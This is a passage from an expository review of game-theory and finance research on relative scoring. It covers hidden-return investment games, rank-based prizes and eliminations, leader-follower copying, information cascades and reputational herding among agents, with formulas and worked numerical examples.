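By this measure, Agent 3, which has the exact prior, is the least aggressive agent in both markets. With comparison, it also doesn't hold the largest total position in the nonlinear market. It holds 12.04, while Agent 2, which has the least accurate prior, holds 13.43.

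Averaging absolute positions also favors agents with noisy beliefs, because a large bet on a fall counts as much as a large bet on a rise. For example, starting estimates centered on 5 percent with a spread of 10 points have an average absolute size of about 9 percent. This effect can't fully explain the gap in the nonlinear market, where none of the starting estimates are negative. Deng and colleagues don't discuss that gap.

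The experiment also tested Agent 3's influence by changing the priors of only the wrong agents, Agents 1 and 2. Any real change in Agent 3's position under comparison must therefore come from them. That position rose by 3 percent in the linear market and 9 percent in the nonlinear one. If these increases are more than noise, the less accurate agents influenced the most accurate one.

### Influence depends on position size, not accuracy

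The source of influence is easier to see if each agent holds a fixed belief about the return. Alone, agent j would hold δ_j × μ_j/σ², where μ_j is the return rate it believes in. Putting this into the equilibrium formula for N agents gives the amount that agent j adds to agent i's position:

pull of j on i = θ_i/(1 − mean θ) × δ_j × μ_j/(N × σ²)

An agent's influence is proportional to its risk tolerance times its believed return. The true return doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent doesn't gain influence by having a more accurate belief.

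Suppose the true return is 1 and three agents believe it is 1, 2 and 1.5. Each has a risk tolerance of 1 and a competition weight of 0.5, and σ² is 1.

| Agent's belief | Position alone | Added by comparison | Equilibrium position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

If everyone had believed the correct value, all three would have held 2. The others' errors raise the accurate agent's position from 2 to 2.5, and the agent with the largest error holds the largest position and contributes most to this increase. Raising any one agent's belief by 1 would raise each rival's position by 1/3, whether or not the new belief was closer to the truth.

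Comparison with others can make an agent buy an asset that it correctly expects to return nothing. Suppose the true return is zero and the other two agents believe it is 2. The accurate agent would hold nothing without the comparison, but in equilibrium it holds 1.33, only to avoid falling behind if the others get lucky.

Certainty can give an agent more influence, because it affects how much the agent would hold alone. If the hidden rate is constant, an agent with exponential utility holds

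s = δ × estimate/(σ² + V × time remaining)

so a more certain agent takes a larger position for the same estimate. With a volatility of 15 percent, half a year to go and an estimate of 5 percent, an agent with no doubt holds 22 percent more than one whose spread is 10 points, and has 22 percent more pull. But an agent that was equally certain of a wrong estimate of 10 percent would have twice the pull of the one that was certain of 5 percent. Confidence and accuracy go together in Deng and colleagues' simulation only because they centered every prior on the true rate.

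When agents hold different beliefs, comparison can also cause herding, meaning that their positions move together. With equal priors, the agents' positions are already perfectly correlated without comparison. Suppose instead that three equally risk-tolerant agents trade on unrelated beliefs, so that their solo positions vary independently and by similar amounts. Comparison adds a share of the same group average to each position. This raises the correlation between any two agents' positions from 0 to 0.5 at a competition weight of 0.5, and to 0.89 at a weight of 0.8. The scoring rule alone causes this herding, since no agent has changed its beliefs about the asset.

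Each agent in this game has to know or anticipate its rivals' holdings to hedge against them, but it never uses those holdings to infer what its rivals know. If the model allowed this, and Agent 1 knew that Agent 3 had the exact starting rate, Agent 1 could improve its own estimate by working backward from Agent 3's position. An accurate agent could well lead a group that made such inferences.

### Two later games with a hidden return

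*Partial Information in a Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Game* studies investors who weigh the average of their score against its variance without knowing the stock's return rate. The rate has two possible values. In one version it is fixed, and in the other it switches between a good-market value and a bad-market value. All the investors start with the same prior and update the probability of the higher rate from the same prices, so none is better informed.

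If each investor uses one competition weight throughout, the equilibrium has the same structure as in the known-return game. A common term now reflects what investors have learned about the market, and comparison multiplies it by the same factor as before. When the rate is fixed, the investors' probability can swing widely before it settles, and they trade heavily to protect themselves against these swings. This protection matters much less when the rate keeps switching, because the probability stays nearer the middle.

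The model also allows separate competition weights for the average and the variance of the score. With a weight on the average only, the paper's formula gives positions slightly smaller than investors would choose alone. The reduction is 5 percent with ten investors and a weight of 0.5. Risk increases only when investors also want a steady lead, since they then have to hold what their rivals hold. The paper, however, attributes the larger positions to investors' wish to increase their expected lead.

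The paper's main concern is that comparison could deepen losses. In its example, ten investors trade for ten years. The true return rate is 20 percent, but in the hidden-return case they think it could also be 2 percent. The paper counts the investors whose wealth falls below a warning level in 100 simulations. When the investors know the rate, a competition weight of 0.2 makes no visible difference. When the rate is hidden, the same weight reduces the probability that no investor triggers a warning by more than 20 percent and raises the probability that all ten do by about 25 percent.

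The paper calls this "downward self-reinforcement" and suggests that a simultaneous fall in everyone's wealth tends to lead to further falls. The equilibrium formula has no such feedback, because positions depend on time and the investors' shared probability but not on anyone's wealth. A simpler explanation is that a weight of 0.2 makes every position about 25 percent larger, so all the investors lose more when their shared estimate is wrong. When they know that the return is 20 percent and the volatility is only 10 percent, they rarely lose enough for the larger positions to matter.

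*Partial Information Breeds Systemic Risk* (Huang and Sun, 2024) had made systemic risk the headline of this work. The later paper says more cautiously that comparison may worsen fire sales, in which funds that sell quickly push down prices and force other funds to sell. Trades don't move the price in the model, so it can show that many funds get into trouble together but not that one fund's sales bring down another.

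In the game that Souganidis and Zariphopoulou published in May 2026, the return rate is constant but unknown, and again all the investors have the same prior and the same observations. They treat each investor as having sold a contract that pays the benchmark at the end date. The investor sets aside enough to cover the contract and invests the rest as if there were no competitors. If the benchmark is θ times the group's average wealth, the amount set aside doesn't depend on what investors have learned about the return. If the benchmark is a more complicated function of the average, new information can change the contract's value, and investors hedge against that as well.

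Neither game can show whether the best-informed agent leads, because no agent in either game is better informed than the others. A large group also limits how much one agent can influence the others through the scoring rule. With 1,000 agents and a common competition weight of 0.5, an agent that raises its solo position by $1,000 adds only $1 to each rival's position. Group size doesn't dilute an error that all the agents share. If all 1,000 overestimate the return and would each hold $1,000 too much alone, comparison makes each hold $2,000 too much.

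## Ranks, prizes and eliminations: when competitors gamble, copy or separate

In the investment games above, every dollar of lead over the group's average raises an agent's score. In many contests, only rank counts, so an agent's best strategy depends on which ranks win a prize. Among equal agents, a single top prize rewards gambling and acting differently from the others, while eliminating the agent in last place rewards caution and copying.

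Suppose three rivals each score between 40 and 60, with every score equally likely. A fourth agent can play the same way or take a gamble that scores 0 or 100 with equal chance. Its average score is 50 either way. It might also be able to copy one rival's choices exactly, in which case the two tie and a coin toss decides who ranks higher. The table gives the fourth agent's chance of a prize.

| Who wins a prize | Plays like the rivals | Gambles | Copies one rival |
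|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Top two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone but last place | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The gamble raises the chances of first place and last place from 1/4 to 1/2 each. Copying lowers both chances to 1/6, because the two tied agents share whatever rank they get. The copied rival's chances change in the same way, so under elimination it has no reason to hide what it is doing.

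With a single top prize, gambling remains the better choice even if all three rivals gamble. The fourth agent then wins 1/4 of the time by gambling and only 1/8 by playing safe. If all four gamble, they take far more risk than before without winning any more often.

Copying can also sustain itself when the last-place agent is eliminated. If all four agents make identical choices, each has a 1/4 chance of finishing last. An agent that chooses independently instead finishes either above all the others or below them all, so its chance of finishing last rises to 1/2. Choosing independently also doubles its chance of finishing first, so a top prize gives agents a reason to stop copying.

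*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives the general rule for contests in which a fixed share of entrants win. A contestant should make its results more variable and less correlated with the others' if fewer than half win, and do the opposite if more than half win. When all contestants can adjust their risk, this is each one's best choice whatever the others do.

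### When agents can choose any gamble

The dividing line at one half depends on limiting contestants to symmetric gambles, as Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, point out. In their model, contestants can choose any spread of results that has a fixed average and no result below zero. In equilibrium, each extra point adds the same amount to an agent's expected prize, up to the highest result anyone aims for. If some points were worth more than others, agents could gain by shifting their gambles towards them. For four agents with an average of 50, the equilibrium results are:

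| | Top prize | Elimination of last place |
|---|---|---|
| Range of results | 0 to 200 | 0 to 67 |
| Median result | 25 | 58 |
| Typical swing (standard deviation) | 57 | 19 |
| Chance of a result below 20 | 46% | 11% |

Under a top prize, most results are poor and a few are excellent. Elimination cuts the typical swing to a third of its size under a top prize, but some risk remains. Under elimination, agents usually finish a little above the average but occasionally do very badly. An agent that scored exactly 50 every time would usually lose to rivals that took this risk.

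In both cases the four agents use the same strategy, but their results are uncorrelated because each agent draws its result independently. An observer who compared only the results would find no herding.

Agents take more risk when more of them compete for a single prize. In equilibrium, the highest result they aim for is the average times the number of agents, so ten agents with an average of 50 would aim as high as 500. Fang and colleagues show that moving prize money from the best performer to the worst can also increase risk-taking, because an agent that fails then loses less money. They also cite work by Jin and Noe in which rank rewards and strong rewards for absolute performance each encourage gambling, but combining the two reduces it.

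*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) extends this approach to competitors whose costs depend on the spread of results they choose. Rank contests are one special case.

### Gambling against the odds

A top prize can even make agents accept bets that lose money on average. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models n players who each start with an amount x₀, which then changes randomly with volatility σ and an average daily change, or drift, of μ. Each player sees only its own amount and decides when to stop. A player that reaches zero is out, and whoever stops at the highest amount wins the whole prize.

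If the drift is negative, a player paid according to its own result would stop at once. But if everyone else stops at once, a player can win almost for certain by continuing until it is slightly ahead. Stopping immediately is therefore not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, players must be indifferent between stopping and continuing at every amount they might stop at, and this determines the chance that a player finishes at or below x:

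F(x) = [ (1/n) × (exp(−2μx/σ²) − 1) / (exp(−2μx₀/σ²) − 1) ]^(1/(n−1))

The formula applies until F reaches 1. With two players and no drift, it makes every final amount between 0 and 2x₀ equally likely. The players' attitudes to risk don't matter, because only the winner gets a prize.

The equilibrium exists only if the drift is below log(1 + 1/(n − 1)) × σ²/(2x₀). Otherwise, players would always want to continue. For two players who start with 100 and whose amounts typically swing by 10 a day, the limit is a gain of about 0.35 a day.

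A slightly unfavorable gamble can produce larger losses than a very unfavorable one. In the same two-player example, the average total loss is 2.8 percent with a drift of −0.1 a day, 8.6 percent at −1 and only 1.5 percent at −10. The loss is smaller at −10 because the players stop much sooner. Seel and Strack conclude that a contest is an unreliable way to pay agents when the owner bears their losses, and that paying for absolute results would avoid the problem.

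A player who starts behind takes more risk. If one player starts with 60 and the other with 100, and the drift is zero, the weaker player first gambles until it has either 100 or nothing. It goes broke 40 percent of the time. The other 60 percent of the time, it continues exactly as the stronger player does and wins half of those contests, so it wins 30 percent overall.

### Risk as a substitute for effort

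The models above hold the average result or the odds fixed. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), agents can also improve their average result by working harder. The agent with the higher output wins the larger prize. Working harder is a burden to the agent, while making output more variable is not. In the only equilibrium, agents take excessive risk and put in little effort.

Risk weakens the link between effort and winning. If two equal agents' outputs each have a typical swing of 10, one extra unit of effort raises an agent's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. At a swing of 20, it adds only about 1.4 points. If both agents choose high risk before choosing their effort, they therefore have less reason to work hard. Each still wins half the time, but with less effort.

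This incentive depends on the agents seeing themselves as equals. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that agents may take less risk when each wrongly believes it is the stronger one, since luck would threaten the advantage they think they have.

Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the agent with the "most moderate" output, which can sustain low risk and high effort. But a designer who mainly wants effort may prefer a single top prize. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), players choose both their effort and the random part of their output, and giving the whole prize to the winner maximizes expected effort for a wide variety of effort costs.

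### The leader copies the challenger

Equal agents competing for one prize try to be different, but once one of them is ahead, it can benefit from copying the other. Suppose agent A has 110 points, agent B has 100, and one round remains. Each must stake 20 points on one of two independent coin tosses, red or blue. If both choose the same toss, they win or lose together and A finishes 10 points ahead. If they choose different tosses, B overtakes A only when B's toss succeeds and A's fails, which happens a quarter of the time.

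So A wants to copy B, and B wants to avoid being copied. If A sees B's choice before choosing, B cannot win. If B sees A's choice before choosing, B wins 1/4 of the time. If they choose at the same time, each should pick a color at random, and B wins 1/8 of the time.

Here the agent in front, A, copies B, which reverses the leadership claim in Deng and colleagues' simulation. The copying doesn't suggest that B knows anything useful, because A would copy B even if B's bet lost money on average. A shared loss leaves A's lead intact.

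Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, finds the same pattern in an endless race, such as two laboratories trying to develop a better superconductor. In each period, both players choose between two research paths. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same path, and their chances are independent if they choose different ones. Each success moves a player up one step, and the players divide a fixed total payoff according to the gap between them. A player far ahead has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a bigger lead, so it tries to choose the same path as its rival. The rival has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind, so it tries to choose a different path.

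When the paths are equally promising, both players choose at random. When one is slightly better, the leader favors it and the challenger favors the worse one. In the coin example, if red succeeds 60 percent of the time and blue 50 percent, A should bet on red 60 percent of the time and B only 40 percent. B gives up some expected points to differ from A, and the gap grows by 0.8 points on average.

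The result holds only if neither path is much better than the other, because otherwise both players take the better one. It also requires exactly two players, choosing simultaneously. Cabral compares the race to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race can shadow the other boat but has no such simple strategy against a fleet. A leader whose two challengers bet on different tosses can match only one of them.

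Competitors can also protect or attack a lead by changing how much risk they take. In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003), the leader chooses a safe technology and the challenger a risky one. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) similarly finds that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The same advice applies to contests with several rounds or with handicaps, according to *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004), though contestants who are neither strong nor weak may do best with moderate risk. Playing safe protects the leader's own score, but the leader must copy the challenger's gamble to avoid being overtaken if it succeeds.

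### Fund managers competing for clients' money

Competition among fund managers combines a prize with a reward that grows with the size of the lead. Basak and Makarov (2011), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management*, model two managers whose clients respond to year-end results. The ratio of a manager's return to the rival's has no effect on how much new money comes in until it passes a threshold, after which the inflow rises with the ratio.

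Each manager avoids finishing near the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a manager's assets must reach 1.2 times the rival's before extra inflows begin. Under the formula, a manager with a relative risk tolerance of 0.25 never plans to finish between 8 and 27 percent ahead. A manager with a tolerance of 0.5 avoids finishing anywhere from 4 percent behind to 37 percent ahead. Both would rather lose clearly to the rival in some market conditions and win clearly in others.

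During the year, the managers' behavior depends on the gap between them:

- A manager who is well ahead and has a relative risk tolerance below 1 moves towards the portfolio that the rival would choose without competition. A bolder manager moves away from it.
- A manager who is well behind invests almost as if there were no contest.
- When the two are close, they gamble in opposite directions. The more cautious manager cuts risk and the bolder one adds risk.

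Among cautious managers, too, the leader copies the manager behind. Basak and Makarov cite an estimate that the average fund manager is in this cautious group.

These predictions hold only if the threshold is high enough. If it is low, two managers with similar risk tolerance can have several equilibria, because either could be the winner in the same market conditions. If their risk tolerances are very different, there may be no equilibrium in fixed strategies. In a simplified version of that case with the managers close together, the cautious manager takes more risk than usual, the reverse of the response in the list, and the bolder one chooses at random between taking more risk and taking less.

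Relative goals can also affect market prices. In *Relative Performance Equilibrium in Financial Markets*, Palomino studies a market with a few informed managers who try to maximize their relative performance. They choose riskier portfolios than they would if they maximized their own results, and prices reflect more information. The extra risk can therefore benefit outsiders who learn from prices.

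Whether relative pay causes managers to herd also depends on the rest of the contract. In Kapur and Timmermann's *Relative Performance Evaluation Contracts and Asset Market Equilibrium*, clients choose how much of a manager's pay depends on relative results. The effect on herding depends critically on whether the contract is only just attractive enough for the manager to accept.

### Agents selected for having taken risks

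A contest can also fill a population with risk-takers by removing the losers, even if the agents, unlike those above, neither understand the contest nor choose their risk. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) models a large population in which each agent inherits one fixed gamble. Agents meet in random groups, and the one with the highest result leaves enough copies of itself to replace the whole group. A gamble takes over if the agents that inherit it always win more than their share of contests against the alternatives.

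Whether gambling spreads depends on the size of the groups. One example compares a safe option that always pays 1 with a gamble that also averages 1 but pays 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In pairs, the safe agent beats the gambler two times out of three, so if half the population gambles, only 42 percent does in the next generation. In groups of five, the winner is more likely to be a gambler, and the gamblers' share rises from 50 to 60 percent. Gambling eventually takes over in groups of that size or larger.

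Even in pairs, some gambles beat the safe option more often than they lose to it. One that pays 1.5 two times out of three and nothing otherwise also averages 1, but it wins two contests out of three. It loses more often than it wins against the gamble that pays 2.5, and that gamble usually loses to the safe option. Selection in pairs therefore doesn't consistently favor either more or less risk.

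In large enough groups, selection favors the gamble with the best chance of extremely high results, even if its other results are poor. This changes when the entire population competes in a single contest. For example, suppose one gamble scores 1 or 2 with equal chance, and another scores 0 or 2. The first is never worse, and in random groups it takes over. But in one huge contest somebody almost always scores 2, so a random tie-break picks the winner and the population alternates between the two gambles. A gamble still dominates such a contest nearly all the time if it can reach higher results than the other ever can.

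If the rules change and a top prize is removed, an agent that was gambling to win it can stop, but an agent that inherited its risk-taking will keep gambling. Training methods that replace the weakest agents with copies of the strongest can select for inherited risk-taking, so an agent may take large risks even if nobody has told it about a contest.

### Predictions for each scoring rule

| Scoring rule | Predicted risk | Predicted similarity | Who follows whom |
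|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract part of the group's average | Higher, if risk tolerance doesn't depend on wealth and all bet on the same asset | Positions move together if beliefs differ | Everyone follows the average, on which the largest positions have the most effect |
| Top prize, equal agents | High | Low, as each tries to differ | Nobody |
| Eliminate last place, equal agents | Low, with occasional very bad results | High if agents can copy one another | Agents follow whichever rivals they can copy |
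| Top prize, two agents, one ahead | Challenger gambles; leader plays safe or matches the gamble | Leader seeks it; challenger avoids it | The leader follows the challenger |
| Inflows above a threshold, two managers | When close, the bolder adds risk and the more cautious cuts it | Low when close; higher when a cautious manager is well ahead | A cautious manager who is ahead follows the rival |
| Winner's copies replace its group | Can be low in pairs; favors extreme high results in large groups | One type usually takes over, but its results can be independent | Nobody; agents inherit their behavior |

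## When agents can watch or anticipate the better informed

The best-informed agent leads in the ordinary sense, with followers who react to it, if the others can see its actions, know that it is well informed, and gain from copying it. In the hidden-return game, no agent can lead this way because agents hedge against one another's holdings but never learn from them. When information passes between agents, accurate agents can lead without any relative scoring. Relative scoring can weaken their leadership or make agents copy for reasons unrelated to what the leader knows.

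### Herds that need no comparison

An information cascade starts when agents acting in sequence find earlier choices so persuasive that they ignore their own information. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the idea in 1992. *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) describes a simple version. An investment pays either 1 or −1, with equal chance, and rejecting it pays nothing. Each agent has a private signal, good or bad, and all signals are equally accurate. Agents see earlier agents' choices but not their signals. Each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and the investment's true value.

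Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time. The first agent follows its signal. The second follows its own signal if it agrees with the first agent's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both invest, the third agent puts the chance of a good investment at 75 percent before seeing its own signal. A bad signal would lower this only to 57 percent, so it invests either way, and its choice reveals nothing about its signal. Every later agent is in the same position, so a hundred investments in a row are no better evidence than the first two.

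In this example, the first two agents start a cascade 79 percent of the time. If they make different choices, the evidence cancels out and the next two start over. About 25 percent of cascades settle on the wrong choice, slightly better than the 30 percent error rate of one agent acting alone. A majority vote among 11 agents who each followed their own signal would be wrong only 8 percent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review three decades of such models and conclude that watching others can pool information efficiently but can also stop learning completely.

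A better-informed agent can start or overturn a herd, but how far the others follow depends on what they know about that agent. The table includes one added agent whose signal is right 90 percent of the time. The percentages are the other agents' estimates of the chance that the investment is good.

| What the others see | If they know its accuracy | If they think it is an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
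| It acts first and invests | 90%; everyone invests | 70%; the next agent still uses its own signal |
| Two ordinary agents invest, then it rejects | 25%; everyone after it rejects | 57%; the next agent goes back to its own signal |

If everyone follows the accurate agent from the start, the herd is wrong 10 percent of the time. That is better than an ordinary cascade but slightly worse than the vote among 11 ordinary agents, because the followers' own signals are not used.

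Agents who trust their own signals too much can help the group. March and Ziegelmeyer analyze a population in which half the agents weigh the evidence correctly, a sixth copy others blindly, and a third give their own signals too much weight. After the first two agents invest, the third still has a one-in-three chance of following its own signal, so others can still learn from its choice. This helps if agents know how common each type is. But if they know only how often each choice has turned out to be right, the group can become extremely confident and wrong.

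A herd can also form when agents act in no particular order. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* includes a version in which forecasters differ in ability. Only those more accurate than the average copier look for information themselves. The others ask randomly chosen peers, most of whom are also copying, and cannot tell which peers are experts. As the group grows, the experts' share shrinks towards zero, and nearly the whole group can still settle on the wrong forecast.

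In financial markets, copying an informed buyer may be unprofitable because the purchase has already raised the price. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, reports that cascades rarely occur when prices adjust continuously to what trades reveal. In the example above, the price after two purchases would reflect the 75 percent estimate. An agent whose bad signal lowered its own estimate to 57 percent would consider that price too high and sell, so its trade would still reveal its signal. In the investment games in earlier sections, trades don't move the price, so price changes can't prevent cascades in this way.

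### Who moves first

Agents that can wait may prefer to let someone better informed go first. Suppose one agent has a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, another has one that is right 70 percent of the time, and both lose a little by waiting. The second agent can raise its accuracy from 70 to 90 percent by waiting and copying the first. The better-informed agent gains nothing by waiting, because the other's choice would never change its own, so it moves first.

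Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, studies agents who choose when to act and privately know how accurate their signals are. The agent with the most accurate signal has the least reason to wait, so it acts first. In equilibrium, a delay is followed by a sudden cascade of investment. If more accurate agents wait less, the others can judge the first mover's accuracy from how long it waited, so an agent can become known as the best informed without anyone announcing it.

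However, *Strategic delay and information cascades* (Cartwright, 2015) corrects Zhang's equilibrium and shows that the others follow in a cascade only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. Agents still delay strategically in the corrected equilibrium.

The order of moves can reverse if agents also see how the first investment turns out. In *Who goes first?*, Wagner (2018) studies a game in which all agents can invest in identical projects. The first investment reveals to everyone whether the projects are worthwhile, so each agent would like somebody else to take the risk. When information is very unequal, the poorly informed tend to "drive out" the well informed.

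This happens because an accurate signal can make an agent very optimistic, and a very optimistic agent waits only if it expects a rival to invest soon. In equilibrium, the less-informed agent must therefore be more likely to invest at any moment. The others learn a good deal from its waiting, but it learns little from theirs, so it stays less informed. If nobody else invests, it is certain to do so eventually, even if the project is bad, and it bears most of the cost. The better-informed agents become less and less likely to invest, although they still expect a profit. The least-informed agent therefore goes first, and the others react to its result rather than its judgment.

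A well-informed agent may also avoid moving first if imitators would reduce its profit. In a model of entry into new markets, Rasmusen and Yoon find that more accurate information can strengthen the incentive to delay. A player may even choose less precise information to deter imitation.

### More than two possible states

The investment in the cascade example has two possible states, good and bad. With only two states, a group's starting belief doesn't affect whether it eventually learns the right action, provided that the belief rules out neither state. In *Herding with Multiple States*, Chen (2026) proves that with three or more states, the starting belief can determine whether the group learns the right action or herds on a wrong one.

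In one of Chen's examples, speculators decide in turn whether to buy a stock that may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. A buyer gains 1 if the stock is undervalued, because the price recovers, or if it is overvalued, by riding the bubble. A buyer loses 1 if the stock is fairly valued. Each speculator gets a signal equal to the stock's state (numbered 1, 2 or 3) plus noise that follows a bell curve.

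If the three states are equally likely at the start, even the strongest possible evidence of fair value raises its probability only from 33 to 45 percent. Everyone therefore buys regardless of their signal, and if the stock is fairly valued they all lose. Because fair value lies in the middle, a higher signal is evidence against undervaluation but also for overvaluation, so no signal can make a speculator nearly certain of fair value.

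In a closely related example, the group does learn when it starts from almost any belief at which signals can still change an agent's choice. The exceptions include beliefs that give the two outer states exactly equal probability. These can lead the group to herd on the wrong action, but if the two probabilities differ slightly, the group usually reaches the right one.

Whether the group learns also depends on which actions are available. Suppose speculators can also sell a small amount, which is the best choice if the stock is overvalued. With bell-curve noise, the group then learns whatever its starting belief, because a speculator with a very high signal sells instead of buying, and the others can learn from that. If the noise has a particular skewed shape, the group can herd on the wrong action from any starting belief that gives every state some chance, because no signal provides overwhelming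 evidence against undervaluation.

Chen's key requirement, escapability, is that for every action, private signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence that the action is wrong. If this fails, the group can herd on a wrong action from at least one starting belief. An accurate agent that arrives late to such a herd can correct it only if its evidence is strong enough to change its own action, because the others see only that action.

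### Relative scoring among unequally informed investors

Under relative scoring, an agent has a reason to learn what its rivals know even if it doesn't expect to profit from the knowledge directly. Suppose an agent in a large group has a competition weight of 0.5. Its rivals will each hold either $100 or −$100 of a stock, depending on a report they have read. To protect its relative score, the agent needs to hold $50 in the first case and −$50 in the second. It can't tell which case applies without reading the report, so the report is useful even if the agent doubts its conclusions.

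García and Strobl (2011), in *Relative Wealth Concerns and Complementarities in Information Acquisition*, find this kind of herding in a market where investors choose what information to acquire and can also learn from prices. Information normally loses value as more investors obtain it, because prices come to reflect it. When investors care how their wealth compares with others', information can instead gain value as more of them obtain it, and they herd on the same information and try to mimic one another's strategies.

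Investors who already have the information attract others because there are enough of them to affect relative wealth, not because they know more. Different communities can settle on different information, so several equilibria are possible, and García and Strobl show that a tiny change in fundamentals can then make the price jump. An outside observer might attribute the similar trades to a shared source, although the scoring rule led the investors to choose the same one.

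Investors can also try to anticipate what better-informed rivals will do. *How Much Should We Care About What Others Know?* (Bank and Sedrakjan, 2025) models a game in which investors receive private, imperfect warnings just before a price jump. They don't see one another's warnings or trades, and the price jumps too soon for anyone to copy a rival. But they know how often each type of investor receives warnings and how accurate those warnings are. An investor who receives a warning therefore considers both what it implies for the price and how many rivals have probably received one.

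In the simulations, investors care only about relative wealth. If their rivals' warnings become both very frequent and very accurate, the less-informed investors lose as much as if they had started with 15 percent less wealth. If the rivals have no useful warnings, the gain is only about 5 percent. Yet the less-informed investors hardly change their positions in response to what the rivals know. They can recover their losses only by getting better warnings themselves, and accuracy helps more than frequency. Once the rivals' warnings are accurate enough, even getting a warning before every jump doesn't make up for having less accurate warnings than the rivals.

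Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Stackelberg Games with Asymmetric Information*, add the missing ingredient, visible trades. One investor knows the stock's true return rate. The other, the follower, knows only that the rate has one of two values, and watches both the price and the informed investor's trades. The follower adds a fixed share of the informed investor's position to its own:

share copied = θ/(2 − θ)

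where θ is the follower's competition weight. The share is a third at a weight of 0.5 and two thirds at 0.8.

This copying is a hedge, although it resembles learning from a leader and Huang and Zhu call it "information learning". The follower updates its belief about the return rate from prices alone. It copies the informed investor because that investor's wealth makes up half of the average in the follower's score. By the same formula, it would copy the same share of an ignorant rival's position, and at a weight of zero it would copy nothing.

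Suppose the stock earns no more than the safe asset. Without competition, the informed investor would hold none of the stock, while the follower, misled by some lucky price rises, would hold $100 of it. If both have a competition weight of 0.5, Huang and Zhu's formulas give the informed investor an average position of $50 and the follower one of $150. As in the hidden-return game, the better-informed agent buys a stock that it expects to earn no more than the safe asset, only as a hedge.

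The equilibrium formula for that game gives the same two positions. A follower that watches the trades doesn't have to work out what its rival holds, but it still makes the same mistake. If it drew the right conclusion from the informed investor's trades, it would want no position of its own, and both would end up holding nothing.

Huang and Zhu also let the informed investor randomize its trades to conceal what it knows. They build this motive into its objective as a reward for randomness. In this model, the concealment doesn't affect the follower's beliefs because the follower doesn't use the trades to estimate the return, but it would matter if the follower did.

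In *Asset pricing with heterogeneous beliefs and relative performance* (2013), where trading also sets prices, agents with different beliefs trade more similarly if they care about relative performance, and dominant agents have less impact. Similar trading directly lowers the volatility of the stock's return, but dominant agents' weaker impact can raise it. Overall, volatility rises when agents expect large differences in final performance and falls when they expect small ones.

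### Reputations and prizes

An agent may also copy others to look well informed, which economists call reputational herding. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, managers act in sequence and don't know their own ability. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, while the others see only noise, so two managers who agree both look more able. The second manager may therefore ignore their own contrary information and copy the first, who may not be the better informed of the two.

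Being compared with each other can give agents an incentive to disagree rather than agree. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who simultaneously advise an evaluator on a question with two equally likely answers. Each expert is either wise, with a signal that is always right, or normal, with a signal that is sometimes wrong. The evaluator starts with more confidence in one expert, and may or may not learn the correct answer after hearing their advice.

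Suppose the evaluator believes there is an 80 percent chance that the stronger expert is wise and a 20 percent chance that the weaker one is. A normal expert's signal is right 70 percent of the time. The table shows how the evaluator's beliefs about the two experts change if the evaluator never learns the answer and assumes that both are honest.

| | Stronger expert | Weaker expert | Gap in points |
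|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| They agree | 83.4% | 25.8% | 57.6 |
| They disagree | 70.8% | 4.4% | 66.4 |

If the stronger expert cares only about its own reputation, it prefers to agree with the weaker one. It can't see the weaker expert's advice, but its own signal is the best guide to that advice, so it reports the signal honestly. A stronger expert that cares about the gap between their reputations prefers to disagree, because disagreement lowers its own reputation but lowers the weaker expert's much more. It therefore has a reason to contradict its own signal.

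A sensible evaluator would expect some of this and discount the advice. Even so, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez prove that complete honesty is not an equilibrium when the experts' reputations are far enough apart and the evaluator is unlikely to learn the answer. An expert with a much stronger reputation may contradict its signal every time. More accurate signals can make the problem worse, because they help the stronger expert predict what the weaker one will advise. Experts stay honest if their reputations are equal or if the evaluator is likely enough to learn the answer.

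In the previous section's two-agent coin contest, the leading agent copied its challenger because a shared result preserved its lead. Here the more reputable expert avoids agreeing with its rival, because agreement would be evidence that the rival is wise too. Anyone who followed the more reputable expert in such a case would be following advice that the expert itself didn't believe.

Forecasting contests give even equal agents a reason to differ. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez cite work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which forecasters who compete for rank put too much weight on their private signals. Forecasters share some public information, so honest forecasts cluster around it. A forecaster who moves slightly away from the cluster gives up some accuracy but shares the prize with fewer rivals if the forecast is right. Later work by Lichtendahl and colleagues found that this overweighting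 grows with the number of forecasters.

The same incentive can undermine a leader that everyone can see and knows to be the best informed. Suppose an agent whose signal is right 90 percent of the time chooses publicly, and the agents who follow have signals that are right 70 percent of the time. If a follower's signal disagrees with the leader's choice, the leader is still 79 percent likely to be right, so under absolute scoring the follower should copy the leader.

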